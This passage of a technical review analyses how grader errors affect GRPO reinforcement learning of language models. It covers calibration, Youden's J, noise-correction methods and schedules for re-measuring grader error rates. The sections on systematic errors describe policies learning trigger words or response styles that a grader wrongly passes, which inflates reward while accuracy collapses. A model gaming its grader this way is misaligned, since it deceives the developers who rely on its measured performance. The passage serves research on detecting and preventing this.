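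B's lower AUC seems a more likely explanation, but it is also an imperfect measure. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, so a grader can score well partly by recognizing easy issues, while training compares only attempts at the same issue. Best-of-32 also compares attempts at the same issue, but it depends only on which attempt the grader ranks first, and B could have ranked the other 31 much worse than A did. An AUC computed separately for each issue would be more informative. Subtracting 1.39 from A's log-odds and repeating the training run would test calibration directly, since the subtraction changes neither AUC nor best-of-32 results.

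The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a calibrated reward produces the same average gradient as the true labels, but this is not true in general. A grader that gives every response a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its average gradient is zero, while the true labels would push the policy toward correct responses. The argument requires each score to equal the chance of success for that response. Calibration guarantees this only on average across responses with the same score.

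A larger experiment compared four rewards for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model: the result of running software tests, the final SWE-RM grader's score, a combination of the two, and the score from a grader that Shum and colleagues call poorly calibrated. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the combined reward scored 54.8%, and the model trained with tests alone scored 51.8%. The table gives the results on four other benchmarks, in percent.

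| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated grader did far worse everywhere, but it differed from SWE-RM in more than calibration. It was a third early model, not verifier B, and was trained on 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000. Those examples came from a single collection of issues, with one success for every two failures. The grader also had a lower AUC. In the paper's ratio experiment, similar differences in the ratio of successes to failures barely changed AUC, so the lower AUC is more plausibly due to the small, narrow training set than to the ratio.

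The combined reward limits the damage from a bad score. An attempt that resolves the issue receives 1 plus its score, while a completed attempt that fails receives only its score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never outrank a successful one. But when all 16 attempts at an issue fail, the ranking depends mainly on the score, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the differences in score full weight. Shum and colleagues filtered out issues that were too difficult, which should make such groups less common.

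## What happens when training moves the base rate?

As a policy improves, more of its responses are correct, so the base rate rises. With pass/fail rewards, this changes how often individual verdicts are right, but not the direction GRPO pushes the policy in. That direction depends only on the sign of Youden's J, provided the grader's errors are random and their rates stay fixed. The larger danger is that training changes the error rates too, especially when the policy can learn to write incorrect responses that pass.

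### Why GRPO can learn from mostly wrong verdicts

Suppose the example judge (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3) grades a policy that improves from 10% to 90% correct. As calculated earlier, the judge's precision rises from 0.25 to 0.96, and the share of correct responses among those it rejects rises from 2% to 56%. Most of the responses GRPO reinforces early in training are therefore incorrect, and most of those it discourages late in training are correct.

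Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why this doesn't have to stop the policy from learning. A correct response earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and an incorrect one earns the FPR. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is the same for both, and divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In large groups, the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses is therefore

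(TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = FPR + J·π is the pass rate and π the base rate. For the example judge:

| Base rate | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, incorrect | Gap (J/σ) | Gap with a perfect grader | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.12 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.61 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.16 | −1.47 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 0.49 |

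At a base rate of 90%, most of the responses the grader fails are correct, but only because correct responses are so common. The grader fails 10% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones, so the average advantage is still positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones.

To turn the gap into a speed, Rad and colleagues first consider a policy that has only two options, a correct response and an incorrect one. Training raises the log-odds of the correct one at a rate of η·π(1 − π)·J/σ, where η is the learning rate. Accuracy changes by π(1 − π) times the change in log-odds, so

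rate of change of π = η · (J/σ) · [π(1 − π)]²

Every factor except J is positive when π is between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises toward 100% if J is positive, falls toward zero if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. The base rate affects only the speed. With the example judge, the policy improves about 7.6 times as fast at a base rate of 50% as at 10%. By this formula, moving from 10% to 90% takes about 1.9 times as many steps as with a perfect grader.

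A KL penalty changes the prediction, because training then stops where the penalty balances the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lower the final accuracy. In their analysis, the final log-odds of a correct response equal the starting log-odds plus J/(βσ), where β is the penalty coefficient and σ is measured at the end of training. On a problem the policy initially solves 10% of the time, β = 1 gives a final accuracy of 45% with a perfect grader and 27% with the example judge. With β = 0.3, the figures are nearly 100% and about 98%, so the errors lower final accuracy much more when the penalty is strong.

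### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy after training |
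|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was surprisingly severe for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the policy may have started writing responses that exceeded the length limit. These responses got zero reward even when they were correct, which would have lowered J further.

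The experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, because they all stopped after two passes through the data.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast the remaining errors disappear late in training, but their formula predicts that false negatives should do more damage at that stage. The remaining error falls roughly as 1/t² without false negatives, where t is the number of steps, but only as 1/t with them.

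The base rate explains this better. When 12.8% of responses are correct, the grader with only false negatives passes 4% of responses and the one with only false positives passes 74%. The first grader has a much smaller σ, so its J/σ is 2.3 times as large. In groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25 because most of the first grader's groups contain no passes and produce no update. The order reverses once the policy solves more than half of its problems. False positives are therefore worse only on hard problems, at least when errors are random.

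*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite asymmetry. When two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives did. Because these problems are easy, the policies may have spent much of their training above 50% accuracy, where J/σ predicts this asymmetry.

In the same experiments, extra compute didn't close the accuracy gap caused by noise. But the extra compute went into sampling more responses per problem, which makes each update more precise without changing J. The experiments therefore didn't directly test whether more training steps would close the gap.

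*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

Some results don't fit the theory, though. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points. Researchers disagree about the cause. The test problems may have been in the model's training data, or GRPO's limit on the size of each update may have amplified behaviors that already worked. The gain was much smaller or absent for other model families. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* ran the same control on Qwen3-1.7B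 and found a statistically insignificant gain of 0.65 points.

### How a wrong prior enters

If a grader's scores are converted to pass/fail rewards, prior mismatch can put the cut-off in the wrong place, which changes TPR and FPR and therefore J. This is why J was 0.375 for verifier A and 0.625 for verifier B, even though both used a cut-off of 0.5.

A misplaced cut-off can slow or stop learning but can't reverse it. If the grader was calibrated in training and label shift holds, a higher score is always stronger evidence that the response is correct. Any cut-off then passes at least as large a share of correct responses as of incorrect ones, so J can't be negative.

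J is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate of the grader's *training* data, because a score above that rate means that the evidence favors "correct". This cut-off doesn't depend on the policy's current accuracy. A developer who keeps correcting the scores for the policy's rising base rate, but leaves the cut-off at 0.5, will therefore change J during training. For verifier B:

| Policy's base rate | J, original scores | J/σ, original scores | J, corrected scores | J/σ, corrected scores |
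|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.625 | 1.54 | 0 | none |
| 20% | 0.625 | 1.36 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.625 | 1.33 | 0.4375 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 0.625 | 1.48 | 0 | none |

At a base rate of 5%, no corrected score exceeds 0.5, so every response fails, and at 95% every response passes. These verdicts are the most accurate ones available, but they give every response the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Corrected scores are therefore suited to deciding whether to trust a response, but not to producing these rewards.

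GRPO divides by σ, which also depends on the cut-off, so the cut-off with the highest J isn't always best. At a base rate of 5%, a cut-off that passes only the top row of the table has a J of 0.375 but a J/σ of 1.83, compared with 1.54 for the cut-off with the highest J. A stricter cut-off can therefore speed up learning when correct responses are rare. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so it learns fastest at the cut-off with the highest J.

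### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a developer knows the error rates, each reward r can be replaced with

(r − FPR) / J

With the example judge, a pass then counts as 1.17 and a fail as −0.5, so correct responses average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. This applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each response, and averaging the corrected scores over all responses gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate of accuracy.

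El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels this correction because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. They therefore also replace σ with an estimate of the true labels' standard deviation. To get it, they compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to the grader's random errors. For Dr. GRPO, they use the corrected reward without dividing it by anything.

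They estimated the error rates before training on 20% of the dataset, after corrupting half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. Then they trained two small policies with off-the-shelf reward models, whose scores they converted to pass or fail. These are the results for Dr. GRPO:

| Task | Policy | Reward model | J | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
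| Math | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Math | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Math | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Math | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

All six results improved, by up to 6.7 points in math and 1.5 in code, but noise removal may not be the reason. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the FPR in the numerator, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This makes the updates larger relative to the KL penalty, as a smaller β would. In tests with artificial noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B sometimes did better than the same model trained on perfect rewards (71.0% against 65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction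 acts as regularization, but this result could also mean that the standard settings were too cautious. Training on uncorrected rewards with β multiplied by J would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The results for ordinary GRPO also suggest that small gains are hard to interpret. With the Llama-based reward model, the full method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. Correcting only the reward lowered it to 72.8%, even though GRPO should cancel that correction. This 3.7-point drop is larger than the full method's gain, so differences between training runs may be large. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take these results as evidence that both parts of the method are necessary.

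With Dr. GRPO, errors in the estimated rates do little harm because they only make the multiplier somewhat too large or too small. For the same reason, the correction can't help when the grader favors the wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong reference answers matched the policy's mistakes.

### Errors that affect a whole group

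*Rate or Fate?* flipped each verdict independently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also flipped every test result for a whole group of responses at once. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed on 90 others.

The policy tolerated group-level flips well. Gupta and Joshi report that with up to 15% of groups flipped, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the clean run's. In Plesner and colleagues' expanded results, the late-training average stayed within 1 point of the clean baseline at every rate tested up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a general tolerance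 threshold.

Flipping individual responses lowers the validation score more than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, J is 0.8 in both cases, but the best validation score was 0.891 with group-level flips and 0.864 with response-level flips, compared with 0.900 for the clean baseline. When all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and produces no update, while flipping one response gives it an advantage of −2.6 even though it is correct. Such groups become more common as the base rate rises, so independent errors add more noise late in training.

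Errors by real graders did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted the test results, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. The small grader had a TPR above 90% but low precision. Plesner and colleagues note that low precision can result from a poor policy as well as cause one. They did only one run with each grader.

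### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

A random error is equally likely on every response with the same true label. A systematic error depends on a feature of the response, such as its format or wording, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which start at about 20% correct and reach about 90% after training with the exact checker.

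Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its true positive rate started near zero. The policies learned to get around the rule, and then their accuracy rose.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. One checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving because almost every response passed. Other checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Final accuracy was 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

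The checkers in the word experiments passed every correct answer, so their TPR was 1 and J was 1 − FPR, which can't be negative. Accuracy should therefore never have fallen under the two-option formula, but it did. The formula fails because a real policy learns habits that affect correct and incorrect responses together.

Suppose a policy answers in its usual style 95% of the time, is right in 20% of those answers, and the grader scores them all correctly. The other 5% of the time, it uses a style that always passes but is right only 1% of the time. J starts at 0.94. The average reward is 0.2 for the usual style and 1 for the other, so training favors the other style. Once the policy uses only that style, the pass rate has risen from 24% to 100% and accuracy has fallen from 19% to 1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the starting error rates, would estimate accuracy at 100%.

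Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how common the triggering behavior is at the start of training and whether it tends to occur with correct answers. Common behaviors led to collapse when they occurred with wrong answers and usually led to a plateau when they occurred with correct ones. Rare behaviors that occurred with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

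The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. When the researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept them on only one side of the right number, its initial FPR fell but the final result got worse.

Graders with naturally occurring errors show a similar pattern. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 of 10 training runs with an LLM judge collapsed after the policy found responses that the judge wrongly passed. Errors that the policy couldn't exploit did less damage. In another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

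Most of this evidence comes from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also note that no one has tested noise correction on false positives that a policy can exploit.

### Keeping the grader up to date

Several recent methods update a grader or its error rates during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model and uses the model's verdicts to keep updating the estimated false negative rate. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the policy trained with this correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. The method suits checkers that rarely pass wrong answers, because rechecking rejections can't detect a rising false positive rate.

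*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after every few policy updates. It reuses the original labels but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But weighting can't supply labels for kinds of responses that the original policy almost never produced.

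*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) requires fresh labels whenever the policy's responses or the verifier change. For each update, the system applies it, runs a second verifier or skips it, according to rules tested on labeled examples. If no rule keeps the estimated share of harmful updates low enough, the system skips every update. The guarantee on harmful updates held in 57 of 60 runs with different kinds of verifier error.

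Renewing such a guarantee takes many labeled examples. By Hu and colleagues' formula, choosing among 20 rules with a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence takes about 1,400. Doing this ten times in one run takes about 1,900 each time, because the 5% risk of error has to cover all ten choices.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* calibrated its grader once, on 1,024 labeled responses from other models, and kept it fixed. On 25,600 responses from the policy in training, the grader's expected calibration error was 0.074, and the gap between reward and accuracy stayed stable. This is encouraging, but the base rate didn't move far, since training lasted only 100 steps and raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%. In a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the grader's average score was 0.28 when only 17% of responses were correct.

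Using a trusted checker occasionally can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact checker on every tenth step mostly repaired plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the behavior that triggered false positives and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### When to measure the error rates again

A rising base rate alone isn't a reason to remeasure TPR and FPR. If the errors are random and their rates are stable, J stays the same and GRPO keeps moving the policy in the right direction. The developer only has to update quantities that depend on the base rate, such as precision.

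But the rates often change. Zhou and colleagues found that graders tend to miss more of a stronger policy's mistakes. J can therefore fall even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, warns that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, rejection rates and disagreement among verifiers. These signals are easy to collect, but a pass rate can rise because the policy improved or because the grader got worse.

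Labeling a few passed responses can distinguish a change in the base rate from a change in the judge's error rates. If the error rates are fixed and J is positive, pass rate and precision must rise together, because both increase with the base rate. If the pass rate rises while precision falls, the error rates have changed. With the example judge, a pass rate of 60% should come with a precision of 0.75. A random sample of 30 passed responses would usually be enough to detect a drop in precision to 0.4, but not to 0.65. A pass rate above 90%, the judge's TPR, would be a warning even without labels, because it could happen only by chance if the error rates were fixed.

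It makes sense to fully re-estimate TPR and FPR when this check fails, when the grader or the mix of problems changes, and before reporting a corrected accuracy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. That is too infrequent to catch exploitation in time, since Egashira and colleagues saw the FPR approach 1 within about 50 steps. Early in a run, checking a few passed responses every 10 or 20 steps seems more sensible, although none of these studies compares schedules.

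The labels needed for a full estimate also change as the policy improves. At a base rate of 10%, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 20 correct ones, so the TPR is hard to measure. At 90%, it contains about 20 incorrect ones, and an FPR estimate of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Developers therefore have to label more responses late in training to measure the FPR, which a policy can raise by exploiting the grader.
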